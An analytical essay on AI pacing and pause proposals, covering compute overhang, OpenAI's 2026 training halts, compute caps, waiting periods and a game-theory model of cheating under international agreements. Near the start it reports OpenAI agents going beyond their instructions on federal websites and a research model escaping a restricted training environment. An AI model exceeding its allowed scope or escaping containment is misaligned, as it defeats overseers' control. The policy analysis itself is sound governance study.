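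The Associated Press confirmed a second halt on 26 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the halt to a separate incident on 20 September, when an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment.

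On 28 September OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety, Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release it in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

OpenAI named a condition in advance and slowed down when it judged that a model might have met it. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it was already behind Anthropic commercially. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A company that only wanted speed would probably have found a reason to carry on.

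The halts are weaker evidence than they appear, though. OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Liu quotes sceptics who suspected that the halts were marketing or a cover for disappointing training runs, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they were right. OpenAI was also under pressure from lawmakers after several embarrassing incidents, so it might have stopped even without any promise.

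The second halt was also short. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI released a later version of the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted that month.

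The two halts lasted about three weeks in total. If chips and algorithms together keep improving 7.5-fold a year, three weeks adds only about 12% to effective compute (7.5^(3/52) ≈ 1.12). Someone who believes the overhang argument has almost no reason to oppose halts this short. OpenAI's behaviour was therefore consistent with the argument, but it doesn't show whether the company would accept a delay of a year or more.

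There is little evidence on rivals. OpenAI's charter, which Alexander quotes, commits the company to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first. This would typically apply when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander asked who decides what the chance is and which projects count as careful, and the charter leaves both judgments largely to OpenAI.

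If early AGI is safer because less compute has piled up, the same holds when a competitor builds it. OpenAI could fairly answer that the builder matters too. But then its reason for hurrying is that it trusts itself more than its rivals, and a reader should judge that claim separately from the argument about compute.

The last test is whether OpenAI would accept a delay that left no overhang, for example because chip production stopped too. OpenAI did not propose one in its 2023 posts, and its more recent reasoning suggests it might refuse. In a passage Willison quoted in September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI. A delay without overhang would not satisfy someone who holds that view.

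The company's main reason for speed had apparently changed, while its preference for speed remained. That would fit rationalisation, but circumstances had also changed. By 2026 compute was scarce and AI agents were breaking into real computer systems, so defence was a more urgent reason than it had been in 2023. Pachocki also warned that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, and OpenAI halted training later that month.

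### Commercial reasons to slow down

By September 2026, according to Condon, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Critics began to charge that these calls, like the arguments for speed, served the developers' own interests. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, accepts in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that safety concerns motivate the calls, but argues that slower progress would also ease several problems that rapid improvement has caused for the leading developers.

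One of these problems is the capability overhang, the unused potential of existing AI systems. Thompson had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to profit by selling a model together with its harness, the software that lets the model act as an agent. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that Microsoft now runs models from several companies in a single harness of its own. Customers who can easily switch models have less reason to stay with either Anthropic or OpenAI. If models improved more slowly, the two companies would have more time to build products that are harder to replace.

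Albergotti (2026) similarly suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public.

Commercial interest can therefore explain both a company that hurries and one that asks everyone to slow down. It is more useful to ask what the company stands to lose. A slowdown that binds the whole industry could protect the leaders from challengers, so a leading company gives up fairly little by calling for one. A company that halts alone gives its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI took that risk with its halts, since no rule made its competitors stop, and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A call for an industry-wide slowdown is weaker evidence of sincerity than halting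 alone, whoever makes it.

### How much weight to give to motive

A company's endorsement is worth little as evidence if the company would have made the same argument either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this precise:

*new odds = old odds × (chance they would argue this if it were true / chance they would argue this if it were false)*

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an early AGI is safer. If OpenAI would say so with 90% probability if it were true and 80% if it were false, hearing it from OpenAI should raise the reader's estimate only to about 53%. An outsider with nothing to gain might say so with 60% probability if it were true and 20% if it were false, which would raise the estimate to 75%. A strong motive to endorse a claim makes the endorsement very weak evidence, but the motive doesn't make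 the claim less likely to be true.

Outsiders can check most of the argument without relying on anyone's endorsement. They can measure chip prices, algorithmic efficiency and how far behind open-weight models are, and Heninger could look for past examples of catch-up growth without asking any AI company. OpenAI's motives matter more for claims that only it can vouch for, such as how well its safeguards work and what it will do when its systems become more dangerous.

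The case for using compute now and slowing down later depends heavily on that last point. The 2026 halts are a fairly good reason to believe OpenAI would stop for a few weeks after a visible failure, but a much weaker reason to believe it would stop for a year, before anything had gone wrong, while a rival was catching up.

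## Designing a delay that leaves less to catch up

A delay causes a jump only if inputs pile up while it lasts and developers can use them all at once when it ends. Heninger's ban, which lapses completely after five years, meets both conditions. People who want to slow AI down can reply that overhang is a fault of bans like this one. A better design would stop more of the inputs from piling up, or control how quickly developers use them afterwards.

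Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes a similar distinction. He thinks halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing means choosing a speed institutions can cope with. He complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. But several groups have made fairly specific proposals, which would leave very different amounts to catch up on.

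### A ban on large training runs and frontier research

One of the strictest proposals came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

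The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could do smaller runs without either.

Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. This limit fits the training thresholds quite well. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

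Since a cap on compute would probably only partly slow algorithmic progress, the draft also restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Interviews and whistleblowers would help to enforce these restrictions.

Chips would still accumulate, because factories could keep making them for data centres that run existing models. If buyers spent the same amount every year and chips kept getting 49% better per dollar, the chips bought ten years from now would have 54 times the total computing power of those bought this year. Even without new chips, developers could immediately train much larger models if the ceiling were lifted, since the frontier runs of 2025 used 10 to 100 times as much compute as it allows.

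Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. If it succeeds, stored compute matters less, because people will know how to make a system safe before anyone can use that compute to build one. The bigger danger is that the halt could collapse early, for example if one side discovers a secret project or a new government withdraws.

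Cheating would also get cheaper. After ten years, hardware equal to those 16 H100s would cost about $9,000 instead of $500,000, and many more people could afford a hidden cluster several times the limit. Better algorithms would make models trained below the ceiling more capable, although the parties could lower the thresholds in response. The treaty also has to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They acknowledge that the political will for any of this does not yet exist.

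### A five-year pause at the level of human experts

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, part of its scenario *AI 2040*, would stop development much later. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 once AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Each country opens its research to the other.

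Unless the two countries also limit chip production, a great deal of compute could pile up. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the world would have almost a hundred times as much in 2040 as in 2035. An early breakdown would be especially dangerous because the paused systems could already do AI research as well as the best people. If the agreement collapsed in 2038, developers could run about 16 times as many copies of them as when the pause began and use those copies to design their successors, so takeoff would probably be very fast.

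But the inspectors would know where the chips were, so after 2040 the two governments could raise the limit on training compute in small steps. That would prevent most of the jump, provided that the agreement continued after the pause, since otherwise each country could train whatever it liked.

Plan A depends on the world reaching 2035 without a disaster and on rivals keeping a bargain for more than a decade. It also keeps very capable systems in existence for five years, and in Gan's takeoff model, a late pause can add more danger than it removes unless safety research is productive or developers withdraw the most dangerous models.

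### Moving compute to customers and safety work

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed a measure that companies could adopt much sooner, a cap on the share of their compute used to make AI more capable (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). In their example, a company starts by using 66% of its compute for this purpose, including the compute that serves customer conversations it later trains on. It uses 17% to serve customers in other ways and 4% for safety and other research that adds little to capabilities. Under a cap, most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, and some goes to safety research and monitoring for misuse.

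Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to negotiate Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

Such a cap leaves less to catch up on than a halt of the same length, because developers keep using new chips and testing new methods. If the company in the example cuts the share of its compute that it uses to improve AI from 66% to 15%, it could later increase that compute 4.4-fold by returning to the old share, however long the cap lasts. Using the earlier conversion, this reserve is worth between six and a half and nine months of progress (log 4.4 / log 15 ≈ 0.55 years, and log 4.4 / log 7.5 ≈ 0.74). The backlog from a three-year halt was two to three years of progress at the old rates,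 and would have kept growing if the halt had continued.

Still, a company could switch that reserve from customers to research quickly, since the chips are already in its data centres. If the cap lapsed suddenly, the company could recover more than half of the year's delay. Raising the cap by a few percentage points every few months would make the recovery more gradual. Customers might resist even a gradual rise, because they would be getting about three times as much of the company's compute as before the cap and would have built businesses on it.

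The cap would also have to withstand deliberate misreporting. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen say this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. Executives could lie, and staff could label capability research as something else or run it on chips rented elsewhere. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error around 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%.

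A company could instead shift compute from serving customers to safety research and leave capability research alone. This wouldn't delay capabilities, so there would be nothing to catch up on. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, doing most of the extra safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial chance is lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research, given his limit on how much customers may lose.

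### Waiting periods instead of a full stop

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants AI to advance more slowly, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023. Models could barely deceive people or act on their own then, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology on bacteria. He considers current models much better subjects and believes one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to the strategy of moving fast first and slowing down later, though Amodei's reason is that there is now more to study, not that less compute has piled up.

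His September plan has three steps. Companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued against stopping altogether in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He calls a pause infeasible as well. None of these objections is about overhang, so a halt that left nothing to catch up on would not satisfy him.

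One of Amodei's proposals for legislation would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time such measures would buy. These are the medians from very uncertain forecasts:

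| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

A wait can delay the later milestone by longer than the wait itself, presumably because every generation of models has to wait and slower research then makes the next generation late as well. In Lifland's model, by contrast, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but if it is roughly right, developers would recover about 94% of the lost time.

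If a government abolished the waiting period, companies could immediately start using their newest models for research. The backlog of unused models would never exceed 90 days' worth, however long the rule had been in force. The rule could fail if a company used a new model secretly, or divided its progress into steps too small to count as significant. In his estimate, Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement.

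*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) compares waiting periods with caps on research compute. It slightly favours caps, which slow development immediately, but argues that making companies use older models for research has longer-term benefits. Political considerations aside, it recommends both.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This rule for ending the pause is clear, but a government that thought it was losing would be under pressure to use its whole backlog at once.

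### A pause by one company

In late 2026, people argued heatedly over whether a company should stop when its rivals haven't agreed to do the same. Scott Alexander attacked a position he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says its supporters hold that companies worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that those companies' employees should quit. He says the supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

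Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that it will happen. His fallback is for the more careful companies to reach dangerous capabilities first and use their lead to make those capabilities safe, which is impossible if those companies stop. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) objects that this amounts to the same plan as people who openly want to dominate AI, since both sides call themselves the good guys and accelerate.

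In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a one-company pause. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped frontier training, and perhaps small-scale capability research. It moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if other companies don't follow. It can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else.

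Alexander and Irving disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. Irving's pause could lead to either. But Irving also points out that a company making a conditional promise would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

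A pause by one company creates little overhang worldwide, because rivals buy the chips and keep training. The company mainly loses its lead. If it stops only its large training runs, it can return with better algorithms and use the chips that serve its customers to catch up. If it stops research too, it will return with fewer improvements of its own, though it can copy some of what rivals have published. In both cases, it will be in a hurry when it resumes, and a promise to resume only at the old pace, as in Gan's replay, would be hard to keep.

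### How long an agreement can deter cheating

Stored compute can also undermine a delay before it ends. If two countries pause together and the one that is behind secretly starts again, any chips that have piled up during the pause will shorten the time it needs to overtake the other. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how quickly this would make an agreement unworkable.

In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from copying. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But as in his takeoff model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches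 up in 5.7, although the gap between the two countries' best models hasn't changed.

The leader has to discover the cheating within that time. If inspectors detect an ongoing violation at an average rate of *m* per month, and the cheat needs *w* months to catch up, then

*chance of discovering it in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)*

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. A country caught cheating in time also gets 1.0, because the other country restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, or (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0).

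As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more. The cost to each country, on the same scale as the payoffs, would be 0.86 at the start, 1.20 after a year and 1.80 after two years. Each gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so after two years neither would agree to pay. The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

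In Gan's next version of the example, the follower also has to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this. Cooperation then becomes safer and worth more to both countries.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | never starts |
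| Two months needed to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader could also cheat more quickly as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race, not half | 10.8 |

The half-cost result is a limit of the model. Gan assumes the pause is scheduled to end after 36 months, and by month 31.8 a cheat could no longer catch up before then.

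These months depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, and he says no evidence guides the values countries place on survival and control. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that a restart is immediate, and that temporarily overtaking a paused leader is a decisive victory. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. A 32% chance of discovery deters governments that weigh gains and losses as Gan assumes, but not a desperate or reckless one, which would still have a 68% chance of cheating successfully.

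The follower in the example also looks too weak to represent China, because its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at equal capability. Parrack estimates that China has about a ninth of America's AI compute, which by Gan's square-root rule would give it about a third of the leader's speed. At the same six-month lag, Gan's results imply that cooperation would then last between 2.5 and 8 months. Slower growth in compute has the opposite effect, and sales of computing power have recently doubled about every nine months, not every six.

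The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. A five-year pause like Plan A's is far longer than 18.9 months, so it would need cheap monitoring, shared safety research or some limit on chips. If the stock of chips stopped growing, a country that cheated would need at least 12 months at any point in the pause, and the agreement would no longer weaken with time. Limiting chip production would protect the agreement while it lasted and reduce the jump afterwards. Keeping chips in monitored facilities would also help. A secret programme could then use only hidden chips until its government expelled the inspectors, which the other country would notice.

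### A checklist for a proposed delay

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) compares pacing proposals by whether they are conditional, which safeguards and input limits they require, and what has to be verified. Judging the risk of overhang also requires knowing how the delay ends.

1. Which inputs (chips, algorithms, data, money) does it limit, and which keep growing?
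2. How many years of progress would be waiting if it ended tomorrow, and does that number rise every year? It rises under a halt that leaves chip making alone, but stays about the same under a cap on the share of compute used for research.
3. Does it end on a fixed date, or when developers have met a stated safety condition? If there is a condition, who decides whether they have met it?
4. What limits the pace afterwards? A rule that releases compute in steps is much safer than an expiry date, but only if it would survive a change of government or an accusation of cheating.
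5. How much could a participant hide, and how soon could it catch up? Inspectors have to discover the cheating, and the others have to respond, in less time than that. The answer needs recalculating as chips improve.
6. Does every participant gain more from the delay than it pays for monitoring, including the secrets it has to reveal? One that doesn't will probably leave early, when the others are least prepared for a jump.

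## Revising risk estimates for early and late arrival

If extra time affects risk only by helping people prepare, it is easy to adjust a risk estimate for a change in timeline. Suppose each year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. The estimate then rises by 3 points if AGI arrives a year early and falls by 3 points if it arrives a year late.

Overhang and proliferation make the effects of early and late arrival unequal, because an added year can bring new danger as well as time to prepare. As an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% and an extra year of preparation lowers it by 3 points, but a one-year halt also adds 2 points through a jump in capabilities and extra actors. The halt then lowers the risk only to 29%, while a lucky breakthrough that brings AGI forward by a year still raises it to 33%. Early arrival doesn't lower the risk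 by 2 points in return, because without a halt developers use new chips as they get them, so there is little backlog to avoid. An early AGI could even bring its own spending overhang.

Losing a year before advanced AI arrives can therefore matter more than gaining a year by halting development. Whether a much later arrival of AI is safer depends on how preparation and danger grow over decades.

### How risk could change with the date

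In the simplest case, preparation always outpaces new dangers, so risk falls steadily the later AI arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably permanent) at 50% if someone had built superintelligence in 2022. Its rough guess is that each year of alignment research lowers this by about 1 percentage point. Natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change together add only 0.003 points a year, about 300 times less than the research removes. Engineered pandemics and other dangerous new technologies add roughly 8% over a century, or 0.08 points a year. On these numbers, waiting lowers total risk for about fifty years.

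The risk from AGI stops falling with later arrival if extra years of preparation stop helping. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* gives one reason this might happen early. Ten years before language models became dominant, nobody was preparing for them. If the system that becomes AGI is equally unexpected, most good alignment research will happen in the last few years, once people can see what kind of system it is. AGI in five years would then be about as dangerous as AGI in fifteen. This is plausible for technical research, but less so for laws, inspections and the security of model weights, which depend less on how the system works.

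Risk falls and then rises if preparation slows down while the surplus and the number of actors keep growing. Suppose alignment research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, so that the annual reduction starts at 1 point, as before, and gradually shrinks. The 0.08 points a year added by other technologies would not outweigh this reduction for about 125 years. For risk to start rising after only 20 years, overhang and extra actors would have to add about 0.6 points a year by then, which is possible but much more than other technologies add.

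*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* doesn't estimate this effect, but it expects a hardware overhang to be harmful on balance, partly because small teams might not be able to afford safety staff. In the worst case it describes, anyone could build superintelligence on a personal computer. Bostrom lists a similar outcome among the ways a pause could backfire, in which the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it.

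A footnote in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that a delay may lower humanity's chance of survival at first but raise it if people wait long enough. For example, a one-year halt might create a backlog before any new law takes effect, while a ten-year halt might leave time for a working treaty. So finding that one more year of delay would be harmful doesn't show that ten more would be worse.

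### Three reasons AGI might be late

The date alone says little about the danger, because it doesn't explain why AGI took so long.

AGI may need more compute than people expected. This is Sandberg's hardware-limited case, which leaves little surplus for a fast takeoff, and few others could pay for a comparable system. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) expects slower takeoff on longer timelines for a related reason. If each improvement in AI is harder to make, AGI arrives later and progress after it is slower too. (Davidson's finding that easy AGI goes with fast takeoff is the other side of this.)

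Governments may instead have agreed to slow development. That could leave a surplus of computing power, but also inspectors and chip records that help control the catch-up for as long as the agreement holds.

The most dangerous possibility is the software-limited case, in which AGI depends on a missing idea that someone finds late. The compute surplus could then be large, and many actors could afford to try the idea as soon as it spread. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* describes a scenario in which language models arrive when the hardware of the 2030s is already available. Safety researchers might also have spent years studying the wrong kind of system.

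In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg saw a further problem with ideas that arrive late. He thought that if AI seemed stuck apart from an occasional advance, it might be important to have institutions ready for a sudden breakthrough. But most people would not expect one, so they would have little reason to maintain expensive safeguards for decades, and those safeguards could be weakest when the breakthrough came.

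### A weighted example

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if AGI arrives early. If it arrives late, the chance depends on what caused the delay. The weights in the table are the probabilities that two forecasters might assign to each cause, given that AGI arrived late. All the numbers are invented.

| Why AGI arrived late | Chance of catastrophe | Weights, first forecaster | Weights, second forecaster |
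|---|---|---|---|
| It needed more compute than expected | 15% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Governments deliberately slowed it | 20% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Someone found a missing idea late | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Late risk overall** | | **23.5%** | **37%** |

On learning that AGI will be late, the first forecaster should lower the estimate from 30% to 23.5%, and the second should raise it to 37%. They agree on how dangerous each case is and disagree only on how likely each one is. If the first two causes stay in the first forecaster's ratio of five to three, late arrival is more dangerous than early arrival when the missing idea has a weight above about 0.4.

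One forecaster could also use both sets of weights, each for a different arrival date. If AGI arrived in 2040, a shortage of compute might well explain the wait. That explanation would be harder to believe for arrival in 2060. At the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, sales of AI computing power would grow almost 10,000-fold in a decade, and even much slower growth would leave an enormous stock of chips. If AGI had still not arrived by then, the cause would probably be something other than a lack of hardware. The overall risk could therefore rise from 23.5% for arrival in 2040 to 37% for arrival in 2060, even though no individual case had become more dangerous.

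However, 50% may be too high for such a late date. If AI disappointed people for twenty years, investors might stop funding AI data centres, and the surplus would be smaller than the old growth rates suggest. Chips would still improve for other uses, but perhaps not the chips best suited to training AI.

### When an argument multiplies its premises

Many estimates of AI risk break a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Hadshar quotes an example from Carlsmith, who estimated the risk by 2070 for AI systems that can make plans and act on them:

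- it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%);
- people have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%);
- it is much harder to build ones that don't seek power than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%);
- some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than about $1 trillion of damage (65%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Together they give about 14%, and Carlsmith's estimate for a full existential catastrophe was 5%.

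Suppose someone learns that AGI will arrive in 2028. This raises the probability of the first premise to 100%, and it could also raise the third and fourth, because an early date leaves less time to find safe designs and to regulate what companies deploy. Changing only the first premise brings the product to about 21%. If the third also rises to 60% and the fourth to 80% (both invented values), the product is about 38%, so changing only the first would miss almost half of the risk.

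A late date can also raise the probability of several premises at once, though not necessarily the same ones. The next table splits the risks from the weighted example into three steps, again with invented numbers.

| | Early arrival | Late: more compute | Late: deliberately slowed | Late: missing idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a reliable way to align the first AGI | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
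| Laws and agreements fail to restrain its builders | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Someone causes a catastrophe before others can respond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Product** | **30%** | **15%** | **20%** | **50%** |

If AGI arrives early, the first two premises have high probabilities because there is too little time for alignment or regulation. If AGI arrives late because someone finds a missing idea, the last two have high probabilities because progress comes suddenly and there are too many actors to coordinate. Someone who starts with the early estimate and removes only the effect of short timelines would lower the first two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.6 and get a risk of 15%. That estimate is right if AGI arrives late because it needed more compute, but it understates the risk from a late idea by more than a factor of three.

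Averaging each premise's probability across scenarios before multiplying is also a mistake. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and three premises each have a probability of 80% in the first and 20% in the second. Every premise averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But the risk is 51.2% in the first world and 0.8% in the second, so the true average is 26%. The safe method is to calculate the product for each scenario and then average the products.

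In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. But he argues that averages are misleading when the probabilities in the chain are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so he prefers to show the whole range of possible risks. The second forecaster's 37% can mislead in the same way even if it is correct, because it averages cases of 15%, 20% and 50% and doesn't describe any of them.

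### Forecasts that assume an arrival date

Plenty of surveys ask when AGI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is, but few connect the two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on mostly short-range questions. A follow-up survey asked how likely human extinction would be if AGI had arrived by 2070. As Hadshar reports, the median answers were:

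| | 78 superforecasters | 23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Without assuming AGI, the same groups put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and 2%. These figures differ from the estimates that assume AGI by 2070 mostly because AGI has to exist before it can cause extinction. The difference is little help in judging timing, because "by 2070" covers arrival in 2030 and in 2069 alike. AGI that arrives in 2069 also has only three decades to cause extinction before 2100, so late arrival can look safer simply because the forecast covers fewer years after it.

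Counting from the arrival of AGI avoids this. will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus users *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, and they forecast a 2% chance. But the question covers every possible arrival date, so the forecast can't show whether the risk is higher or lower if AGI arrives later.

The most direct evidence comes from *Forecasting thread* (Lifland, 2022). Lifland asked readers of two online forums to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI if AGI arrived in each of several periods. About forty people answered each question. He said he knew of no earlier survey on how AI risk varies with timelines. The middle column gives the median answers, and the last column gives Lifland's own.

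| AGI arrives | Median of respondents | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2030 | about 75% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 65% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 46% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 34% | 45% |

The respondents chose to take part, most were unusually worried about AI, and the poll didn't define AGI. Their risk estimates are therefore a poor guide to what experts in general believe, but the estimates clearly fall as arrival gets later. Only two people gave a clearly higher risk for arrival after 2060 than for the late 2020s. One of them gave estimates that fell from 18% to 15%, then rose to 35% and 45%.

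Lifland's own slope is much gentler. He divided his 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe into three kinds of success. In 10% of cases alignment is fairly easy, and timing hardly matters. In another 20% researchers solve it through hard technical work, which is where he thought extra time would probably help most. In the last 20% they also need governments and companies to slow down and coordinate. He wasn't sure longer timelines helped with this, because the leaders by then might not care about alignment, though he expected a few more warning signs to make up for it.

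Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill of Forethought argue more explicitly that later isn't always better. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They expect the risk of an AI takeover to be lower in the later worlds, because the safety field will have grown and takeoff will probably be slower. But they also each estimated the chance of a near-best future if no takeover happens, by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values, and avoiding later mistakes about what to value.

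| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's separate probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but 2035 is still the best of the three dates.)

Both estimates peak in the middle, mostly for political reasons. Taylor thinks that if the United States gains a decisive lead, the chance of a coup there falls from 22% in the 2027 case to 7% in the 2045 case, as takeoff slows and people are better prepared. But she also thinks the chance that China gains such a lead rises from 10% to 50%, and she puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if it does. She estimates the overall chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power at 76% for 2027, 80% for 2035 and 75% for 2045.

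These figures leave out takeover, so they don't show that 2035 is the safest date. A large enough fall in takeover risk could make 2045 better overall. On MacAskill's numbers, though, 2045 can't be better if the chance of avoiding takeover in 2035 is above about 63%, because the chance in 2045 would have to be more than 100%.

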